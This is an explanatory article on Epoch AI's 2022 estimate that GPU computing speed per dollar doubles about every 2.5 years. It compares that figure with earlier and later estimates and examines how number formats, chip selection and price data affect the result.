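# Epoch's "Trends in GPU Price-Performance" and the doubling time of computing power per dollar

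## What computing power per dollar measures, and what was known before 2022

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip originally designed to draw images for computer games. It carries out many simple calculations at once, which also suits it to training AI models, and GPUs are now the main hardware for that job. A GPU's price-performance is the computing speed a buyer gets per dollar. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI published *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, in which they fitted a trend to 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years (2.46 before rounding). Forecasters use such figures to estimate when a training run of a given size will become affordable, and over long periods the doubling time greatly affects their estimates. A doubling time of 2.5 years multiplies speed per dollar by 16 in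 ten years. Earlier studies of GPUs gave doubling times of 1.5 and 4.4 years, which would multiply it by about 100 and by less than 5 over the same period.

### Units and number formats

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a fractional part. A chip's speed is given in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. The speed on a specification sheet is a theoretical peak, which manufacturers calculate by multiplication instead of timing a program. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) quotes one such calculation for Nvidia's Tesla K40. The chip has 15 processor blocks with 64 units each for 64-bit arithmetic, every unit finishes two operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 745 million cycles a second. Multiplying these numbers gives 1.43 trillion FLOP/s. Real programs run slower, often because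 the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory.

The factor of two in that calculation comes from the fused multiply-add, a single instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By convention, it counts as two operations.

Peak speed also depends on the number format. FP32, or single precision, uses 32 bits for each number, and FP16, or half precision, uses 16. INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits. Arithmetic with fewer bits is less exact, which deep learning usually tolerates, and it needs smaller circuits, so more of them fit on a chip. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, units for multiplying matrices, which is the main operation in AI training. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that each first-generation tensor core multiplied two four-by-four FP16 matrices and added a third, which comes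 to 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle. It also notes that halving the number of bits usually doubles a tensor core's speed. One chip therefore has several peak speeds. If a researcher records FP32 speed for an old chip and tensor-core FP16 speed for a new one, the measured growth rate includes the effect of changing formats.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured FLOP/s per dollar, which is a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price. FLOP per dollar is the total computation a dollar buys over the chip's working life. Calculating this total from peak speed requires assuming how long the owner keeps the chip and what share of its peak speed it reaches in use.

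A hypothetical card costs $1,500 and has a peak speed of 30 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing speed by price gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If the card runs for two years, about 63 million seconds, at 40 percent of its peak, each dollar buys 2 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 6.3 × 10⁷, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, not counting the cost of electricity or the building that houses the card.

FLOP/s per dollar and FLOP per dollar double at the same pace as long as chips' working life and utilization stay the same. If owners keep their chips longer, FLOP per dollar rises even if the hardware doesn't improve. Most models of AI timelines use FLOP per dollar, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "bio-anchors" report, which assumed a 2.5-year doubling time before Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had measured one.

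### From a doubling time to a yearly rate

If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. Researchers often give this rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, each a factor of ten. Since the base-ten logarithm of 2 is about 0.301, a doubling time of T years corresponds to 0.301/T OOMs per year. If T is 2.46, the quantity grows by a factor of about 1.33, or 0.122 OOMs, each year, and takes a little over eight years to grow tenfold.

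Some studies, including Bergal's, track the price of a unit of speed instead of the speed per dollar. The price's halving time equals the doubling time of speed per dollar, but the yearly percentages differ. For example, a 33 percent rise in speed per dollar is a 25 percent fall in the price of speed.

### Moore's law and Huang's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, now the usual form of Moore's law. The law describes how many transistors fit on a chip, but for decades that count was also a fair proxy for speed, because smaller transistors ran faster without overheating the chip. According to The Chip Letter's newsletter article *There's a new law going on*, that link weakened around 2006, and performance gains slowed while transistor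 counts kept rising. A transistor count also doesn't give the price of a finished GPU, which depends on chip size, memory and what buyers will pay as well.

Huang's law comes from a 2018 keynote by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said that the company's GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years. A 25-fold increase is about 4.64 doublings, so the doubling time is 5/4.64, or 1.08 years. Huang contrasted this with a Moore's law of "ten times in five years", which is a doubling every 1.5 years. Moore's own doubling time of two years would give less than a sixfold increase over the same period. Journalists named the law afterwards, and the claim it refers to has changed. According to the *Wall Street Journal* column that popularized it in 2020, the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years, but the column also cited Nvidia data in which performance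 on an important class of AI calculations had more than doubled every year.

Much of the gain came from changes that engineers cannot repeat for long. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's post on Nvidia's own blog, reports how the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, breaks down a thousandfold increase over a decade in the speed at which a single GPU runs trained AI models. He attributes a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to thinning out a model's weights, and 2.5 to better chip manufacturing, the part closest to Moore's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law, as this trend is called, rests on a narrow set of recent chips and mixes formats from FP16 down to 4 bits, and that the number of bits cannot keep shrinking.

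Dally's breakdown does not include price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the peak FP16 speed of each year's fastest Nvidia datacenter GPU grew by 68.7 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling every 1.3 years, while the launch prices of these chips rose by 22.7 percent a year. Dividing the first growth factor by the second gives a gain in speed per dollar of about 37 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu plotted both laws beside their own trend as rough reference points, but acknowledged that the quantities were "not quite comparable".

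### Estimates made before 2022

The longest records cover whole computers and central processors (CPUs), not GPUs. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2002) collected prices and performance for 187 devices, starting with mechanical calculators. He was wary of the most common measure, MIPS (millions of instructions per second), because it ignores how much work each instruction does. His own index used the time to add and multiply for early machines and benchmark programs for later ones. A 2001 version of the study estimated that computing power per dollar had grown 55 percent a year since 1940, doubling every 1.6 years, and the 2002 version gave close to 50 percent, or a doubling about every 1.7 years. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), Nordhaus found that growth was below 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent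 after 1980.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated a similar trend to forecast when computers could emulate a human brain. Using CPU prices in 2007 dollars, they found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Speed per dollar on LINPACK, a floating-point benchmark that solves large systems of linear equations, grew tenfold every 7.7 years, a doubling time of 2.3 years. The choice of unit alone therefore changed the estimate by more than a third. Separate fits to 20-year periods of the MIPS data gave tenfold times between 3.5 and 8.7 years.

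Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended an older series of MIPS per dollar to 2014 and concluded that the exponential trend still held. They gave no doubling time, but AI Impacts derived one from their data. Growth of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years works out to a doubling time of 1.6 years, the figure Hobbhahn and Besiroglu later listed. This matches Nordhaus's estimate, but the two are not fully independent because both series draw largely on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec compiled.

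By 2017 there were signs of a slowdown. Katja Grace (2017) of AI Impacts wrote that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but now seemed to take about twelve. The underlying study, AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing*, used theoretical GPU speeds to estimate a tenfold gain in 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of roughly 3 to 4.8 years. Grace reported "conflicting numbers everywhere" and warned that noise in the data could hide half an order of magnitude (OOM) of progress, which is about four years of progress at 0.122 OOMs per year.

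Two studies of GPUs then came out very far apart. The Median Group, a small research organization, arrived in 2018 at a doubling time of 1.5 years for FP32 speed per dollar. Bergal's FP32 figure is 4.4 years in the comparison that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu drew up, and her own summary is slower still: a tenfold fall in price over roughly 17 years, which is a halving time of about 5.1 years. (Her other headline figures, 10 years for FP16 and 5 for fused multiply-adds in FP16, convert to 3.0 and 1.5 years, against 3.0 and 1.8 in their table. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu do not explain the differences.)

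Both estimates are for FP32, so number formats cannot explain the gap, but the methods differed in several ways. Bergal adjusted for inflation and followed only the hardware with the lowest price per FLOP/s at each moment. She preferred the prices shops and resellers were charging to launch prices, which lengthened the time for a tenfold fall in price per FLOP/s from about 12.5 years to 17. A surge of demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed prices up in 2017, but leaving out the years from 2017 on only shortened the shop-price estimate to 16 years.

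In the discussion under *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance* on the forum LessWrong, the Median Group said it had fitted a line to the logarithms of its data but weighted each point by the square root of its value, because the points did not lie on a straight line. This weighting gives high values more influence on the slope. One commenter found the unweighted fit more convincing. Another suspected that price-performance improved unusually fast from 2007 to 2012 because GPUs were turning from gaming hardware into general-purpose computers. That can explain only part of the gap, since Bergal's series of launch prices also starts in late 2007. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also found errors in the Median Group's estimates, which the group has since corrected.

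Differences in number format explain much of the spread within Bergal's results. Nvidia had only recently begun giving chip area to FP16 arithmetic, and Bergal suggested that FP16 improved quickly partly because it was catching up. Her data for fused multiply-adds cover about five years, over which the trend rises by a little over one order of magnitude. Tensor cores, a new kind of circuit, supplied about half an order of magnitude of that gain. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu counted only nine data points behind the fit, which they thought were too few to trust.

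Their comparison of earlier work contains eight doubling times:

| Estimate | Hardware | Measure, per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal | GPUs | FLOP/s in FP32 | 4.4 |
| Bergal | GPUs | FLOP/s in FP16 | 3.0 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | CPUs | FLOP/s | 2.3 |
| Bergal | GPUs | FLOP/s in FP16, fused multiply-add | 1.8 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | CPUs | MIPS | 1.7 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Various | MIPS | 1.6 |
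| Nordhaus | CPUs | MIPS | 1.6 |
| Median Group | GPUs | FLOP/s in FP32 | 1.5 |

Six of the eight doubling times in the table are shorter than Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2.46 years, although 2.3 is too close to count as a real difference. Only Bergal's FP32 and FP16 figures are longer. The table is therefore hard to reconcile with Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's summary, which describes their rate as "considerably faster than was generally found in prior work" on GPU price-performance.

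The sentence is about GPUs, so one could fairly leave out the CPU studies and the mixed series. Of the four GPU figures that remain, two are slower than the new estimate and two are faster. The slower figures would outnumber the faster ones if the table included the 2017 AI Impacts estimate of 3 to 4.8 years, or if the two faster figures were set aside, one for the Median Group's errors and the other for having only nine data points. On that reading, the new estimate was faster than the GPU trends Epoch had reason to trust, but "generally" is too strong a word because those trends all came from one organization, AI Impacts.

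## How the 2.5-year estimate was made

### Merging two lists of chips

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu combined two existing datasets. One, from the Median Group, listed 223 GPUs by Nvidia and AMD. The other, from the data behind *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019), listed 413 GPUs by Nvidia, AMD and Intel. After merging the 636 entries, they removed duplicates and kept one version of any product whose versions had essentially the same specifications, such as Nvidia's Tesla K40c and K40d. They also dropped every chip from before 2006. That left 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

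Epoch excluded the early chips partly because it doubted they were comparable with later ones. General-purpose GPUs did not exist until about 2005, and CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running non-graphics programs on its chips, arrived in 2007. Epoch also could not verify where the recorded speeds came from, since 14 of the 15 entries it lists from before 2006 had no peak FLOP/s on the data sheet. It gives a less principled reason as well: "The data just looks fishy in the graph." Deleting points because they look odd can bias a fit, but the missing speeds were reason enough to exclude them. AI Impacts had made a similar cut, ignoring launch prices from before late 2007 because it suspected that sparse data had produced a false steep decline.

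For 20 of the GPUs, the recorded FP16 speed was about one-sixtieth of the FP32 speed, while every other GPU was at least as fast in FP16 as in FP32. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought these values might be errors and removed them. This affects only their separate FP16 trend, since all their other results use FP32.

Some of the data's history is unclear. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu describe the 2019 study as covering more than 4,000 GPU models, but Sun and colleagues counted 4,031 products, made up of 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs. Sun and colleagues do not mention price among the product properties they name, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu do not explain in the 2022 report where the 413 prices came from. They also do not explain how two datasets from 2018 and 2019 came to include chips from 2020 and 2021.

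The speeds may not all follow the same convention either. Sun and colleagues used each chip's base clock, the rate it can sustain, whereas Nvidia quotes peak speeds at the higher boost clock, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out. For boards that carry several GPU chips, such as Nvidia's Tesla K80, Sun's team recorded the properties of only one chip. If the merged data pair one chip's speed with the price of the whole board, a two-chip board's performance per dollar appears to be half its true value. Outsiders cannot check this because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published their code but wrote that they could not publish the data.

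*Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) never mentions inflation, so it is unclear whether its prices are in constant dollars. AI Impacts and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) adjust for inflation, while Del Sozzo and colleagues state that they use unadjusted prices. If the 2022 paper's prices are unadjusted and inflation averaged 2 percent a year, its doubling time of 2.46 years becomes about 2.3 years in constant dollars. That is still within the paper's error interval, which has a lower bound of 2.24 years.

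### Fitting the line

If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu therefore used linear regression to fit the equation

log₁₀(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × release date

where b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. For all 470 GPUs, b came out at 0.122, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.111 to 0.134. In years, that is a doubling time of 2.46 and an interval from 2.24 to 2.72. Because the doubling time is inversely proportional to b, an interval that is symmetric around b stretches further on the slow side when expressed in years. The effect is obvious in the smaller groups.

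| Group | GPUs | Doubling time of speed per dollar, years [95% interval] | Doubling time of speed alone, years [95% interval] |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 [2.24, 2.72] | 2.31 [2.14, 2.51] |
| Common in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 [1.54, 3.13] | 2.00 [1.69, 2.43] |
| Monthly leaders | 57 | 2.95 [2.54, 3.52] | 2.69 [2.40, 3.30] |
| FP16 instead of FP32 | 91 | 2.30 [1.69, 3.62] | 2.91 [1.94, 5.83] |

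(The text of the 2022 report gives 2.32 years for FP16, and its tables give 2.30.)

The regression gives every GPU model equal weight, regardless of how many units were sold. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who fit the same kind of line to 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, object that earlier hardware studies, including Epoch's, give too much weight to chips that few people use. The 2.46-year doubling time is best read as the trend for a typical model on the market. Estimating the trend for a typical dollar spent on chips would require sales figures.

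The difference between the two growth rates in each row gives the trend in prices. Across all 470 GPUs, speed grew by 0.130 orders of magnitude a year and speed per dollar by 0.122, so the average price of a GPU rose by just under 2 percent a year. Among the 91 GPUs with FP16 figures, speed per dollar grew faster than speed, so prices in that group fell by about 6 percent a year. Part of the FP16 trend therefore comes from cheaper cards entering the sample. Its interval is also so wide that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu could not distinguish it from the FP32 trend, and they kept FP32 because it gave them the most data.

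The monthly leaders, the GPUs with the highest speed per dollar in each month, improved more slowly than the whole sample. "Trends in GPU Price-Performance" calls the difference statistically significant but does not describe the test. The intervals for the two doubling times overlap between 2.54 and 2.72 years, which does not rule out significance.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a follow-up that modeled the speed of GPUs without their prices, offers a likely explanation. It also found that the top chips improved more slowly, doubling in speed every 2.69 years, compared with 2.34 years for the median chip. It suggests that the best chips had become harder to improve while ordinary ones were still catching up.

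The typical GPU cannot keep gaining on the leaders forever, because it can never overtake them. At the 2022 rates, the gap halves every 15 years. The follow-up therefore placed more confidence in its projection for top chips and considered the one for median chips an overestimate. By the same logic, a forecaster extending the price-performance trend for decades has some reason to use a doubling time closer to 2.95 years than to 2.46.

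### Why 2.5 years and not 2.07

For AI forecasting, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu recommend the doubling time for all GPUs rather than the one for the 26 GPUs common in machine learning, which is the shortest in the table. They identified those 26 by matching the 42 different GPUs named in 75 papers on milestone AI models against their dataset.

"Trends in GPU Price-Performance" mainly attributes the faster improvement among machine-learning GPUs to a change in what laboratories bought. The older machine-learning GPUs offered about average speed per dollar, while the newest were among the better ones. Part of the group's improvement would therefore come from laboratories choosing better GPUs, even if chips in general improved no faster. Speed per dollar grows about 17-fold in ten years at the 2.46-year doubling time for all GPUs, and about 28-fold at the 2.07-year doubling time for machine-learning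 GPUs. A shift over the decade from average GPUs to ones 1.7 times better than average would account for the whole difference, and individual chips differ by far more than that at any given date.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu plausibly suggest that laboratories spent more on top GPUs, but they do not test this explanation. Such spending would steepen the trend in speed, but it would steepen the trend in speed per dollar only if those GPUs were also better value. The fastest chips often sell at a premium, and the 2023 study by Epoch AI found that machine-learning GPUs had historically offered less FP32 speed per dollar than other GPUs. A real improvement in chips designed for AI would also produce the pattern of middling old chips and strong new ones.

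"Trends in GPU Price-Performance" reports that the difference between the doubling times of 2.07 and 2.46 years is not statistically significant. But the 2.07-year estimate used only 26 chips, so the regression was very unlikely to detect a difference of that size. The better reason to prefer 2.46 years is that it is based on 18 times as many chips.

"Trends in GPU Price-Performance" calls a doubling time below two years or above three "implausible given the data". The interval for the average of all GPUs, 2.24 to 2.72 years, supports this, but the interval for the machine-learning group, 1.54 to 3.13 years, extends past both limits. If the uncertainty in the slope follows a bell curve, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that the machine-learning group's doubling time is under two years, and about the same chance that the monthly leaders' is over three. The evidence therefore doesn't rule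 out either possibility for the GPUs that AI laboratories buy or for those that offer the best value on the market.

### The check on GPUs without prices

Requiring a known price might have skewed the sample. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had speeds for 1,848 GPUs, but no prices for most of them. They fitted the speed trend to this larger group and report that it "pretty much aligns exactly" with the trend in their main sample, though they give no doubling time for it. In the follow-up by Epoch AI, which used a similar set of 1,948 GPUs from the same years, the median chip's speed doubled every 2.34 years. The doubling time for the 470 GPUs with prices is 2.31 years.

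GPUs with known prices tended to be faster than the rest, perhaps because more people use powerful chips and so more sources record what they cost. A constant advantage raises the trend line without changing its slope. The check cannot show whether prices followed the same trend in both groups, because the additional GPUs have no known prices.

### Scatter, early chips and comparison lines

When the study appeared on an online forum, one reader noted that the points scatter by more than a factor of ten around the trend and questioned giving the doubling time to three significant figures. The third figure means very little, since the interval runs from 2.24 to 2.72 years. But the slope can be fairly precise even when individual chips scatter widely. If the 470 GPUs were spread evenly over 15 years and typically lay half an order of magnitude (a factor of three) from the line, the standard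 formula would put the error in the slope at about ±0.010 orders of magnitude a year, close to the reported ±0.012. The formula assumes that each chip deviates from the line independently, but GPUs of one generation share a design and a pricing strategy, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Scatter matters more to someone who uses the line to estimate the cost of a particular training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) does this for 124 AI systems, using the trend line's value for speed per dollar at each system's publication date. It acknowledges that buyers can only choose among the GPUs available at the time, that new models arrive irregularly, and that the price of a given GPU has typically fluctuated by a factor of about 1.5 since 2019. At the trend's rate, speed per dollar takes almost a year and a half to improve by that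 much.

The same forum reader thought that the points before 2008 followed a different pattern and guessed by eye that a fit to the later data would give a doubling time of more than four years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu report no such fit. If the reader were right, speed per dollar would have grown less than tenfold from 2008 to 2021, and the remaining growth in the fitted line, roughly a factor of seven, would have to come mostly from the first two years. The few chips from those years could tilt the line, but probably not by that much. A 2023 study by Epoch AI also counts against the guess. Its machine-learning chips date from 2010 onward, and their speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90 percent interval from 1.6 to 2.91. But it covers a different group of chips, and only the unpublished data could show whether the reader was right.

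It is also partly unclear whether a curve would fit better than a line. Epoch AI's follow-up compared straight-line fits with more complicated ones for six GPU features, including core count and memory size but not speed per dollar. None of the more complicated fits explained even one percentage point more of the variation.

Another reader asked how the authors had decided where to start the line for Huang's law in their plot. All the comparison lines start from the same point on the left, so a steeper law drifts ever further above the data, and the gap on the right partly reflects that choice. Sliding the line down would make it pass through more of the points. It would not rescue the law as a description of price-performance, because 25-fold growth every five years amounts to more than 15,000-fold in 15 years, and the fitted trend gives about 70-fold. (Another reader objected to the neglect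 of memory speed, and one of the study's own authors later commented that FP32 was the wrong format to look at for modern machine learning. Epoch's later work took up both points.)

### One kind of hardware in a longer trend

A more far-reaching objection concerns the choice of period. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, starts from a well-known chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that shows computing speed per dollar since 1900. The points curve upward on the chart's logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time keeps shrinking. The post adds a 2023 graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, finds that it fits the trend, and estimates the current doubling time at about 0.93 years.

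On this view, each kind of hardware follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, until another kind replaces it. A 15-year window covers only GPUs, so it misses the replacements that kept the longer trend going. The author expected roughly a tenfold gain by 2030 from ordinary exponential growth and closer to a thousandfold from the accelerating curve.

Commenters criticized the curve, which the author had fitted by eye to Kurzweil's own line. One saw no theoretical reason for its shape. A thousandfold gain in seven years requires a doubling every 0.7 years on average, while a steady doubling time of 0.93 years would give less than a 200-fold gain. When asked about the figure, the author replied that the trend is wobbly and that it was only approximate.

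A former chip designer argued in a comment that progress had been slowing. By their count, successive hundredfold gains in performance per dollar took six years from 1997, nine from 2003 and eleven from 2012, which gives doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. These are all shorter than the 2.46-year estimate, but they are getting longer, whereas the post's curve requires them to get shorter.

Others pointed out that transistors cannot become smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. The author answered that these physical limits constrain the speed of chips, but that their price can still fall as manufacturing becomes cheaper. The former chip designer doubted that prices could fall much, because in 2023 AMD, the maker of the card on the chart, earned an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue. AMD could not have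 cut prices much by giving up profit, though cheaper production could still lower them.

The objection applies to extending the 2006 to 2021 trend, not to the measured slope itself. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu state that their study describes past price-performance and does not project it forward. Data since the post do not show the doubling time it predicted. Epoch AI estimates that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar, weighted by spending on each chip, doubled every 1.7 years from early 2023 to late 2025. That measure differs from the one in the 2022 study, but the pace is a little over half as fast as the post's curve requires.

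## Why later estimates differ from 2.5 years

### Number formats and tensor cores

Hobbhahn later reviewed Epoch AI's 2022 report *Trends in GPU price performance* and wrote that it still seemed accurate in a narrow technical sense but might have misled readers. He had concluded from its FP32 trends that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought, and that most progress in AI came from spending more on larger training runs. He still credited spending with most of the progress, but now thought the true growth in computing power was probably faster than Moore's law. He wrote that FP32 is "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML" because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter number formats. He and Besiroglu had known this when they wrote the report, and he thought they should have stressed it more.

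In the November 2023 study for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn and two co-authors measured the size of the omission by comparing each chip's peak speed in shorter formats with its FP32 speed. On average, tensor cores were about 5 times as fast in TF32 (Nvidia's 19-bit format), 8 times as fast in FP16 and 13 times as fast in INT8. Nvidia's H100 was about 7, 15 and 30 times as fast in the same formats. The averages cover ten chips or fewer per format and exclude chips that gained nothing, so they apply to hardware with dedicated support for the shorter formats.

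Using fewer bits explains only part of these gains. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, the switch from FP32 to FP16 accounts for a factor of two in the eightfold gain. The remaining factor of four comes mostly from the tensor cores, whose matrix instructions reduce the work of moving data around the chip.

The choice of number format can reverse a ranking of chips. Among the chips in the 2023 study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most FP32 computation per dollar. In INT4, which stores whole numbers in four bits, Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivers about ten times as many operations per dollar. INT4 is an extreme case, since training often needs more bits to keep a model accurate. FP32 is still a common yardstick. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts it using Epoch's data, with a warning that AI training typically uses faster,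 less precise arithmetic.

A change of number format can shorten the doubling time. Suppose buyers move from FP32 to tensor-core FP16 over seven years and gain a factor of 8. Since log₁₀(8) is 0.90, the move would add 0.90/7, or about 0.13 OOMs a year. Adding this to the 2022 report's 0.122 OOMs a year gives 0.25, which would reduce the doubling time from 2.46 years to 1.2.

Once everyone has moved to lower precision, growth returns to 0.122 orders of magnitude a year. A forecaster who extended the faster rate for another ten years would overestimate speed per dollar by a factor of about 20. Engineers can halve the number of bits only a few times, since four halvings reduce a 16-bit number to one bit. The FP32 trend therefore understates what AI developers have gained so far, but extending a trend that includes the move to lower precision would exaggerate the gains still to come from it.

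### What each estimate counts

Epoch's later estimates differ from the 2022 one in which chips they cover and how they weight them, as well as in number format. The 2023 estimate again used FP32 but focused on chips common in machine learning. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) tracked leading datacenter GPUs. In 2026, Epoch AI switched to sales data, which gives popular chips more weight. The table compares these estimates with Del Sozzo and colleagues' study of Nvidia datacenter GPUs. Brackets show 90 percent intervals, or 95 percent for the 2022 report.

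| Estimate | Chips and measure of speed | Price | Weighting | Doubling time per dollar (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, FP32 | Purchase price | Each model equally | 2.46 [2.24, 2.72] |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips, FP32 | Launch or rental price, adjusted for inflation | Each model equally | 2.1 [1.6, 2.9] |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading datacenter GPUs, peak speed | One-eighth of an eight-GPU server, adjusted for inflation | No sales weighting | 2.6 |
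| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, speed times bit width | Estimated purchase or procurement price, adjusted for inflation | By spending | 1.7 [1.4, 2.3] |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, FP16 | Launch price, unadjusted | Each model equally | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | The same 68 GPUs, FP32 | Launch price, unadjusted | Each model equally | 2.5 |

In the 2023 study, Epoch AI reported FLOP per dollar and assumed, as Cotra had, that every chip works for two years. That assumption does not affect the doubling time, but the treatment of rented chips could. Google offered its TPUs (tensor processing units, its own AI chips) only for rent, so Epoch used Google Cloud's prices on 3 July 2023 and assumed a 40 percent profit margin. If an old chip rents for less than it did when new, this method makes early chips look like better value and slows the measured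 trend.

The 2.1-year figure is close to the 2.07 years for machine-learning GPUs in the 2022 report, and its interval also includes 2.46 years. The 2023 study's estimate for general GPUs was 2.5 years, which only weakly confirms the 2022 result because the general GPUs in both studies come largely from the same source and the same years.

For the 2024 estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of a DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU server, by eight, so each GPU's price includes a share of the other server hardware and of the links between chips. This makes computation look more expensive, but it affects the growth rate only if the cost of the rest of the server changes at a different rate from the cost of the GPUs. Epoch also adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, whereas the 2026 estimate uses consumer prices.

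### The 2026 estimate

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page that collects its current estimates, put growth in performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, or 0.17 OOMs. Epoch AI derived this from the chips that companies bought in each of the 12 quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ(TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

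where i runs over the 24 types of chip and unitsᵢ is the number sold. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The United States uses the same measure in its export controls. A chip that takes half of a quarter's spending therefore counts for half of the average.

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies operations per second by bit width, which cancels most of the gain from shorter formats. The H100's tensor cores perform about 495 trillion operations a second in TF32, 990 trillion in FP16 and 1,980 trillion in INT8. If TF32 counts as a 32-bit format, 495 × 32, 990 × 16 and 1,980 × 8 all equal 15,840 trillion bit-operations a second. Switching to tensor cores does raise TPP, but Nvidia and AMD had both switched by 2020, before Epoch's series begins.

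The cancellation fails when halving the bits more than doubles the speed. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic and 14,000 trillion in 4-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. The GB300 in Epoch's data belongs to the same generation, and Epoch puts its performance at roughly 200 times that of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The P100 performs 19 trillion FP16 operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 304. The B300's TPP is 184 times as high at 4 bits and 118 times as high at 8 bits, so Epoch evidently used the 4-bit speed.

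Refitting the trend in Epoch's quarterly table with the GB300 scaled down to its 8-bit performance lowers the estimated growth from 49 percent a year to about 40 percent, or a doubling every 2.1 years. Shorter number formats therefore explain only part of the difference from 2.46 years.

The timing of purchases also matters. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which accounted for 79 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025. The fitted line covers just one change of generation, so its slope depends heavily on where the window starts and ends. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in 2.75 years, or about 40 percent a year. Epoch's 90 percent interval, 36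 to 66 percent, comes from resampling the same 12 quarters, so it does not measure how much the rate varies from one generation to the next.

Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch some nine years earlier, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. But this rate combines steady improvement with one-time gains from the introduction of tensor cores and from using the GB300's 4-bit speed.

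Epoch also had to estimate prices, since most of these chips have no list price. It estimated what customers paid for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. It assumed that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjustment for inflation, this raises the chip's performance per dollar by a quarter with no change in the hardware. Epoch held every other chip's price constant, so its estimates don't reflect later discounts.

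Google and Amazon did not sell their chips directly to customers during this period, so Epoch used roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the margin an outside buyer would pay. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300 in late 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 1.9 times. Neither chip appears in the 2023 data, so their later addition steepens the trend. Removing both from the quarterly table lowers growth to about 40 percent a year. Also counting the GB300 at its 8-bit performance lowers growth to about 30 percent, close to the 33 percent a year in the 2022 report.

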